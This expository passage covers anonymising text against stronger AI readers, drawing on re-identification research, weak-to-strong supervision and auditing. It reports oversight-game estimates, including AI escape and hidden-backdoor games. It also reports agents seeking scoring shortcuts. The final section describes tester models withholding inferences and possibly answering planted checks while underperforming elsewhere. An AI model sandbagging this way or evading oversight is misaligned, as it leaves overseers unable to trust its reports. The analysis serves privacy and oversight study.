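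A likely reason is that the first network kept changing while its opponent was learning, whereas the new attacker could train against a fixed one. Readers of a published text have the same advantage, because the text doesn't change while they study it. The training had removed some information about race, since an attacker scored 64.5% when nobody had tried to hide it. Elazar and Goldberg also tried several opponents at once and made the opponent's hidden layer up to 27 times as wide as the attacker's. These changes helped, but none removed all the information about the writers.

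Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in tables of personal data. They trained features to hide a trait such as sex or age from one kind of predictor, then tested whether another kind could infer it. Each predictor usually learned least from the features designed to defeat it. In one case, the features hid the trait well from the predictor used in training, but a simple neural network given two people with different values of the trait could tell which was which about 86% of the time. Neither kind of predictor was a special case of the other, so a predictor may only need to be different from the one used in testing to infer what it missed.

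### The guardian knows the secret

The guardian has a clear advantage over the reader because it usually knows the secret. It can work backwards from the secret to find what in the text points to it. The guardian of the safety memo, for example, knows which plant the memo came from, so it can list everything it knows about that plant and delete any matching details from the memo, including the ferry.

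It would catch the flood only if the guardian knew that the plant had flooded. Knowing both the secret and the text does not help if the guardian lacks the fact that connects them. A web search could supply that fact, and searching for news about one known plant is much easier than searching for news about 40 possible ones. The objection is therefore strong when the guardian can look up the connecting fact, but weak when only colleagues know it, when it comes out after the release, or when the inference relies on something other than a fact, such as a model's familiarity with someone's prose.

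*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha et al., 2024) tested how much it helps to tell a guardian the secret. Its method rewrites a comment to suggest a false trait, such as a low income for someone with a middle income. The rewriter normally sees only the test reader's guess and reasoning, but the researchers also tried revealing the true trait to the rewriter alone or to both models. They used 525 synthetic conversations and had a small model, Phi-3-small, try to infer the traits from the rewritten comments.

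| What the models knew | Traits inferred, Phi-3-small as rewriter | Traits inferred, Llama-3-70B as rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter sees the test reader's reasoning | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| Rewriter also knows the true trait | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| Rewriter and test reader both know it | 8.0% | 13.5% |

Being told the truth helped one rewriter slightly and the other not at all. Aiming for a false trait had a much larger effect, reducing the first figure from 36.0% to 9.5%. Frikha and colleagues suggest that a test reader given the answer may search less carefully for clues. The differences within each column are small enough to be due to chance, and Phi-3-small is not a strong reader, so it might have missed clues that a better one would have found. Still, the experiment gives no sign that being told the secret makes up for an inability to find clues.

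Knowing the secret is more clearly useful for checking the test reader's guesses. The method in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024) compares each guess with the true personal information. This lets the guardian tell which guesses are real leaks, but the guardian still cannot check a guess that the test reader never makes.

### Deleting more than seems necessary

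A guardian whose judgement may be unreliable can allow for mistakes by deleting broadly, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. Broad deletion may remove clues that the guardian didn't recognise, and a weak guardian can do this as well as a strong one.

*GRASP* provides good evidence for this. It compared its 8-billion-parameter guardian with much larger commercial models running the adversarial loop, by having GLM-5 try to infer the traits from each model's rewrites.

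| Guardian | Traits inferred, ordinary comments | Utility | Traits inferred, harder texts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.88 | 46.5% | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| *GRASP*, most private setting | 19.5% | 0.68 | 33.2% | 0.71 |

The small guardian hid more because it had learned in training to delete more, which cost the texts much of their meaning. This weakens the pessimistic argument in one respect, since a guardian's strength did not determine how much it hid. But the small guardian still left a third of the traits in the harder texts exposed.

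The more serious difficulty is deciding how large the margin should be. Once the test reader finds nothing, the guardian can no longer measure whether further deletions help, only how much less useful they make the text. It might keep deleting harmless details until the text is useless, or stop just before reaching the sentence that lets a stronger model infer the secret.

### Can more effort close the gap?

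Another objection is that language models mostly do more cheaply what skilled people could already do. Frikha and colleagues make this point about inferring traits, and Lermen and colleagues make it about identifying people. If so, the stronger model's advantage is mainly speed, and a weaker model could make the same inferences given enough time. The weaker model may have only one text to check, while the stronger model may be working through thousands, with little time for each.

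Some tasks have a ceiling above which extra ability doesn't help. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the example of noughts and crosses, which two competent players always draw. They also had models write programs for a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who can always leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 is certain to win. Once a model discovers this, a cleverer opponent does no better. A short text with one obscure place name may be similar, because any careful reader will look up the name and find the town.

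Identifying people from their writing is different because it depends heavily on familiarity with the writer. Extra reasoning rarely let Claude Fable 5.2 name a user it did not know. A guardian without that familiarity would have to find and read the work of everyone who might have written the text, and it does not know which readers have already read that work. Extra effort can therefore make up for a strong reader's speed, and often for its ability to look things up, but it makes up poorly for what the reader has learned in training.

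### Experiments with weak supervisors

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this related problem, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The larger model was often more accurate than its supervisor.

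Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The weak supervisors averaged about 79% accuracy. The strong models started at 75% and reached 82.5% after training on the weak labels, compared with about 86% for strong models trained on correct labels. Training on the weak labels therefore closed about 46% of the gap between the weak supervisors and the strong models trained on correct labels, a measure researchers call "performance gap recovered".

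Part of the explanation is that the strong model already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only had to show it what to do. But the weak models also had some knowledge that the strong ones lacked. On questions that the weak supervisor got right and a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. The student gained more when the two models' mistakes were less similar at the start.

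Newer methods do much better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel then recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. When the team tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

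Two other recent methods make better use of a weak supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns which of the supervisor's labels to trust and discards the rest. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched or beat training on correct answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answers without having to know the right one, and the strong model learns to answer as it would have with the comments. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), gives less reason for optimism about poor supervisors, finding that the main limits come from the weak model's accuracy and calibration and from how the strong model trains on its labels.

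#### When the stronger model is an opponent

In those experiments the strong model was trying to learn, whereas Engels and colleagues studied games in which it tries to defeat its overseer. They fitted lines relating each side's skill to the model's general ability, measured by Elo, a rating system from chess. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 points, at which the higher-rated side should win about ten times in eleven. The estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, where that helps.

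| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | Which side gains more from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% | Overseer |

The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. These are projections from simplified games in which the researchers told the models to be deceptive, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend.

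A weak guardian releasing a text must hide something from a stronger reader, which also reverses the roles in Mafia, where the stronger side hides from the weaker one. Mafia's results are discouraging for the guardian, because greater ability improved detection more than deception. Backdoor Code is more encouraging, because stronger models were only slightly better at finding the hidden flaws. Neither game involves outside knowledge, which often determines whether a reader can identify someone.

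### Why the successes are hard to transfer

Training on weak labels works partly because a student can ignore its teacher's mistakes. If 90% of the labels are right and the errors are fairly random, the student can learn the general rule and apply it correctly even where the teacher was wrong. But a guardian's mistakes stay in the release. If it finds 90% of the clues that identify people, the other 10% still expose people.

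The successful experiments also depended on having the strong model available. The weak supervisor only had to draw out knowledge that the student already had. A guardian that can run the strong reader doesn't need to forecast what the reader will infer, because it can test the text directly. If the guardian can't run the reader, or is worried about a model from two years in the future, it has nothing to train or comment on.

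Wen and colleagues' agents could also submit unlimited predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. Without that score, they could not have told their good ideas from their bad ones. Even with it, they looked for shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right. A guardian can get correct answers for readers that already exist, as the makers of synthetic interviews did, but nobody has correct answers for what a future reader will infer.

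*Trust Functions* discards unreliable judgements, and a guardian could do something similar by withholding every text it is unsure about. This would protect people whenever the guardian was unsure about the texts from which a stronger model could infer their secrets, for example when it recognised an unusual job but could not tell how many people had it. It would not have helped with the safety memo, because that guardian had no such doubt about the flood.

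## What reliable oversight of a release requires

The table compares the eight cases. The outcomes are not on one scale, since some count people and others count traits or test scores.

| Case | Guardian | Method | What the reader had that the guardian lacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records and film ratings | Insurance commission; Netflix | Deleted names | Knowledge: a voter list, public film ratings | Likely matches for a governor and two film raters |
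| 2010 census | Census Bureau | Swapped households, published counts | Computing power and tools: solving 34 sets of tables together | Race and ethnicity of 560,000 unusual residents inferred, with 95% precision |
| 2020 census | Census Bureau | Added random noise | Nothing that affects the limit | A proven limit, but a loose one (ε of about 18) |
| Forum comments | Reddit users; later, language models | Left out, redacted or rewrote details | Knowledge and reasoning: local habits, scattered clues | GPT-4 inferred 87% of labelled traits, and 42% after five rounds of rewriting |
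| Interview transcripts | Anthropic and its interviewees | Removed some details | Tools: web search | Up to 53 of 1,250 transcripts matched to a person or small group |
| Peer reviews | ICML's organisers | Removed names | Knowledge: the reviewers' other writing, seen in training | Author named for 55% of reviews |
| Cleaned prompts and notes | Presidio and similar tools | Masked listed kinds of detail | Reasoning: combining what the tool left in | 41 to 77% of test subjects identifiable after Presidio, where the text stated the details |
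| Training data | Keyword lists and small classifiers | Deleted documents | Reasoning: deriving what was missing | Biology scores near chance; hacking score down only from 90.5% to 81% |

Wherever protection depended on the guardian recognising every revealing detail, readers found details it had missed. The Census Bureau avoided this problem in 2020 by adding noise to almost every count, and the developers who removed biology from a training corpus avoided it by deleting far more than they needed to.

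More careful checking would have helped the insurance commission and the Bureau. The commission could have bought the voter list, and the Bureau later ran the attack on its own 2010 tables. Checking would not have helped ICML's organisers in 2020, because the models that can now name their reviewers did not exist.

### State the secret and the intended readers

To test whether a secret is safe, someone must first write down what it is and whom it protects. *RAT-Bench* found that GPT-4.1 protected people far better when told exactly what to hide than when told only a third of it.

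The guardian also has to say who will read the release. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB starts its assessment by asking for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. It cites an EU case about a press release, where the court held that the relevant readers included investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person. If a hospital sends patient records to an independent research institute, the relevant reader is the institute. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

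Naming a narrow group of readers is useful only if the release stays with them. Under US health-privacy rules, an expert can approve data for release if there is a "very small" risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify someone. But HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains that the rules do not restrict what anyone does with the data after that, so the recipient may pass it to a reader the expert never considered.

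A written list of secrets also leaves out details nobody thought of, such as the fact that a Reddit user was a student who saw the "left shark" in person. A guardian can reduce this problem by having a capable model try to identify people, then adding the details the model used to the list, as AURA did with Anthropic's interview transcripts.

### Prefer a limit that holds for every reader

For counts and averages over many people, differential privacy gives a provable limit on what any reader can learn from one person's data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish research institute's response to the EDPB's draft, calls such a proof formal evidence. The result of an attempted attack is empirical evidence, and a failed attack shows only that that attack found nothing. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, because the proof gives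 an upper bound on what a release reveals and a successful attack gives a lower bound.

An attack can also expose a faulty program. An auditor inserts an invented record, called a canary, into half of the runs and guesses from each output whether it was there. If the program provides the protection stated by ε = 1, the auditor can be right at most 73% of the time on average, so an auditor who is reliably right 80% of the time has shown that it doesn't.

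Differential privacy makes a release less accurate, and for a single memo or interview the loss is usually too great. Even where the method works, nobody has settled how small its privacy parameter, ε, should be. The EDPB's draft does not mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε. They add that a small ε often makes a large model's predictions too imprecise, so developers choose a larger one. A formal guarantee can therefore provide very little protection, as the total ε for the 2020 census showed.

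### Find out what the test can detect

Without a useful formal limit on what readers can learn from a release, the guardian has to test it. A stronger reader may learn what a weak one misses, so the test should use several readers that are stronger than the guardian and were not involved in the rewriting. These readers should also work at full effort. Desai and colleagues found that this can more than double a model's success at naming writers it knows slightly.

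Brännvall and colleagues argue that guardians should treat such a test as a measuring instrument, with a known error and a smallest leak that it can detect. Suppose a test is meant to identify which records a model trained on, and it wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, it will raise about one false alarm even if the model reveals nothing. It will raise three or more about 8% of the time, so a cautious guardian might worry only at four or more flags. If the model then exposes three people and the test flags all three, the guardian would still miss the leak 37% of the time, because there would be no false alarm to bring the total to four.

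The guardian can learn what a test can detect by trying it on leaks of known size. Brännvall and colleagues cite Anonymeter, a tool whose developers inserted known leaks into artificial data and checked that the measured risk rose with them. For prose, a guardian could plant clues of increasing difficulty, from a street name to mentions of a ferry and a flood, and count how many the test readers find. This only measures how well the test detects the kinds of clue that somebody thought to plant.

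Results should cover the people at greatest risk separately, because an average can hide how high their risk is. The EDPB's standard requires the likelihood of re-identification to be insignificant for every individual. Few tests can show this, because most get their statistical power by pooling many records.

The tester should also be independent of whoever wants to publish. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how Public Transport Victoria replaced the card numbers in Melbourne travel records with random ones, then gave the records to participants in a data competition with no restrictions on their use. Researchers used three tweets about train journeys to find one man's card. A data scientist at the agency had written the privacy assessment, and the data's owner and the chief information officer had approved it. The state's information commissioner later found the assessment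 "flawed in a number of respects". An outside tester might have thought of social media, but would have needed access to the records, which creates another risk.

### Forecast the next reader, with a wide margin

Tests on existing models leave out the models that will read the release next year. A guardian can estimate what those models will infer by extrapolating from past progress, and there is some evidence that this works for a related skill. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a document's prose, and which had supplied its ideas. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right for 27% of documents. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 59%, and the best models now reach 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of capability.

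That correlation describes existing models, and Desai and colleagues did not use it to predict a later model's score. Their results on naming authors suggest that such predictions could be far off. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which came out seven weeks apart, accuracy on the ICML reviews rose by about a seventh, from 48.8% to 55.5%. A guardian who expected the same relative gain on Reddit comments would have predicted a rise from 17% to 19%, but Fable 5.2 reached 31%.

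A guardian can give its test readers more information and computing power than it expects real readers to have, as a safety margin. Brännvall and colleagues point out that this margin covers a better-equipped attacker but may not cover a better method of attack. If a release cannot be undone, extrapolation from these tests is therefore a better reason to withhold a doubtful text than to publish it.

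### Keep a record of earlier releases

Releases that are safe separately can reveal a secret together, so the guardian has to check each new one against everything it has already published. Suppose a company publishes three counts of staff who have filed a complaint:

- one of Ann, Ben and Carl
- one of Ben and Dina
- one of Ann and Dina

If Dina had not complained, Ann and Ben would both have had to, but the first count allows only one complaint among Ann, Ben and Carl. Dina therefore complained and Ann and Ben did not, so the one complaint in the first count was Carl's. Nobody could work out who complained from any one count, but they could from all three together. The example adapts a set of equations from *Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, one of the researchers behind the Netflix attack.

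With differential privacy, the record can be a running total of ε. Ordinary prose has no equivalent number, so the guardian would have to keep every text and give them all to the test readers at once. That archive would attract thieves. It would also lack whatever other organisations have published about the same people, just as an archive at either of the hospitals Alice visited would have lacked the other hospital's release.

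### Make refusals uninformative

A guardian can reveal a secret by refusing to answer a question about it. Shmatikov's lecture includes an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, adapted here to use bonuses. Three employees receive secret bonuses, and a program answers questions about the group unless the answer would reveal anyone's bonus. A reader asks for the total and learns that it is €15,000. The reader then asks for the largest bonus, and the program refuses. The reader can infer that each employee received €5,000, because the largest bonus would reveal an individual's bonus only if all three were equal.

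The largest bonus cannot be below €5,000, because three smaller ones would not add up to the total. If it were above €5,000, the program could safely give the figure, since the reader would not know who received it. The program therefore refuses only if all three bonuses are exactly €5,000, so the reader learns as much from the refusal as from the answer.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addresses this problem. An auditor, the program that decides whether to answer, is simulatable if the reader could predict its decisions without seeing the data. It may use the questions so far and the earlier answers, but not the true answer to the new question. Once the reader knows the total, such an auditor checks whether the next answer would expose any possible set of bonuses with that total. That answer would expose three bonuses of €5,000, so the auditor refuses to answer,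 whatever the real bonuses are.

| Real bonuses (thousands of euros) | Program that looks at the answer | Simulatable auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 3, 4, 8 | Answers 8 | Refuses |
| 1, 2, 12 | Answers 12 | Refuses |

The refusal in the last column is the same in every row, so it reveals nothing about the bonuses.

This protection means refusing many questions whose answers would be harmless. When the secrets are yes-or-no facts, it can mean refusing every question. A count of people with a criminal record would expose everyone in the group if it equalled the group's size, so an auditor that tolerates no possible exposure has to refuse even the first such question. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes accounting for what each refusal reveals when making later decisions. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010)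 applies the simulatable approach to a series of tables made from the same secret records.

The same problem affects hospital tables that reveal why the guardian blurred them and, to a lesser extent, placeholders that mark where a name was. For prose there is no exact solution, because a guardian has to read a memo to know whether it is dangerous. It can instead withhold whole categories, such as every memo about damaged equipment. It can also withhold some harmless memos at random. Suppose 5 of a company's 500 memos would reveal which plant they came from. If head office withholds only those 5, anyone who notices a missing memo knows that it contained something identifying. If head office also withholds 45 harmless ones at random, only one missing memo in ten is dangerous, but the staff lose 45 memos they could have used.

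### Control access when no test is good enough

Some data are too revealing to publish and too useful to lock away. Research data centres let approved researchers work with such data without taking it home. Brännvall and colleagues describe the general arrangement, which they call a secure processing environment:

1. The operator admits users in defined roles and logs what they do.
2. Users analyse the data on the operator's system. They cannot bring in other data without permission, and the operator decides how much computing power they get.
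3. Anything a user wants to take out goes through an "airlock", where a reviewer checks whether it is anonymous for the people who will receive it.
4. If the output passes, it leaves with a log of how the user produced it. Otherwise it goes back for revision.

The rules for the EU's planned health-data system require a public body to review each download so that only non-personal data leaves. Findata, the Finnish authority for research use of health data, asks anyone who wants to export a trained model to fill in a questionnaire about how they built it and what it is for. A set of tools called SACRO-ML checks a model's settings before training and runs attacks on the finished model.

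Controlled access narrows the capability gap directly, because the operator can deny the reader a search engine, a voter list or a large computer. But the operator cannot remove what the reader already knows. A language model may know a great deal, since Fable 5.2 named the writers of thousands of reviews without web access. The operator therefore has to control which models run inside the controlled environment as well as which people log in.

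The reviewer at the airlock is also a guardian, and may be less capable than the eventual reader of the output. But reviewing an output there is easier than reviewing a public release, because a table or a regression result is usually much smaller than the data behind it, and the reviewer can still test it against the original records.

An operator that controls access to a release can revoke that access later, which a publisher cannot do. A company can keep the same control over a model by letting customers query it instead of giving them its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It can limit the number of queries, shorten the answers or shut the service down. Users may get round such limits by opening several accounts, and they keep the answers they have already received.

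A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), the EDPB gives it less weight than a ban in law. All these controls mainly burden honest users, who have to wait for approval and reviews. The controls would also have kept Anthropic's transcripts from most of the people who downloaded them for legitimate reasons.

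### Give every claim of anonymity an expiry date

US health-privacy rules do not require experts to set an expiry date when they declare data de-identified. But some practitioners issue "time-limited certifications", based partly on how they expect computing to improve, according to health department guidance quoted in HealthBlawg's *OCR Releases HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance on De-Identifying PHI* (2012). The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice, but it does not expect a new assessment of data that passed under the EU's 2014 advice, even though nobody in 2014 could have tested a release against today's language models.

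Waiting for a fixed date to reassess a release may be too slow, given how much Fable 5.2 improved on Opus 5.5 in seven weeks. Brännvall and colleagues suggest that each test report should state what would trigger a new assessment, such as a new attack or a change to the release. The arrival of a much stronger model could be another trigger. Money need not be the main obstacle. Desai and colleagues paid only $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a human or an AI wrote them, but cost did keep them from running the more expensive Fable 5.2 on their full collection for that question.

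Retesting conflicts with the good practice of deleting the original data once the work is done. After deletion, nobody can compare the release with one made without a particular person's data, and others can review the method in an old test report but can't repeat it. But if the original data is kept, someone could steal the secret it contains.

After a failed retest, the guardian cannot recall published copies. Li cites the Internet Archive's copy of the web page for Anthropic's interview dataset, saved three days after the launch. The guardian can still stop further downloads, warn the people concerned and publish less next time. If the data is under controlled access, the guardian can also end that access, so an expiry date is much more useful for such data.

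### Can the stronger model do the testing?

If a guardian is trying to prevent Fable 5.2 from inferring something, the obvious test is to ask Fable 5.2 to infer it. The guardian then measures what that model can infer instead of predicting it. The result is weak evidence about later models, and the test creates two problems of its own.

The tester has to see the text, and often the secret too. Desai and colleagues limited this exposure when they tested the ICML reviews. They sent the providers only the text of each review, kept the reviewers' names and the key linking names to reviews, and did the scoring themselves. A guardian can do the same, since a tester does not need to know the right answer. But whenever the model names the right person, the provider may then hold both the text and the name.

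Running the tester locally avoids this but usually means using a weaker model. In the tests of identifying who supplied a document's prose and who supplied its ideas, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, got both right for 63% of documents, compared with 91% for the best closed models. If a developer and the data's owner both agreed, the developer could instead install its strongest model in a secure processing environment.

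The other difficulty is that the tester may not report what it infers. Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of documents in the authorship tests. These responses usually cited a lack of evidence, but 50 mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Counting every missing name as a sign of safety would have misled a guardian, especially in Claude Code, where missing answers were much more common. Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also too low, averaging 17% on public texts, where 27% of its answers were right.

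A test can also make a text look more revealing than it is, as one early run would have done. Claude Code had access to the email address of the account holder, who had written the text under test, and quoted that address when naming the author.

The guardian can check whether a tester model is withholding answers by including texts whose authors it is known to be able to identify. A model that refuses or underperforms on every text will fail this check. But a model that can distinguish the planted texts from the real ones might answer correctly on the planted texts and withhold answers on the rest. Using models from several developers makes it less likely that all of them withhold an answer on the same text. A correct name is easy to verify and proves that the text is exposed, whichever model gives it. When a model gives no name, the guardian still has to decide whether the model couldn't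 identify the author or withheld the answer.
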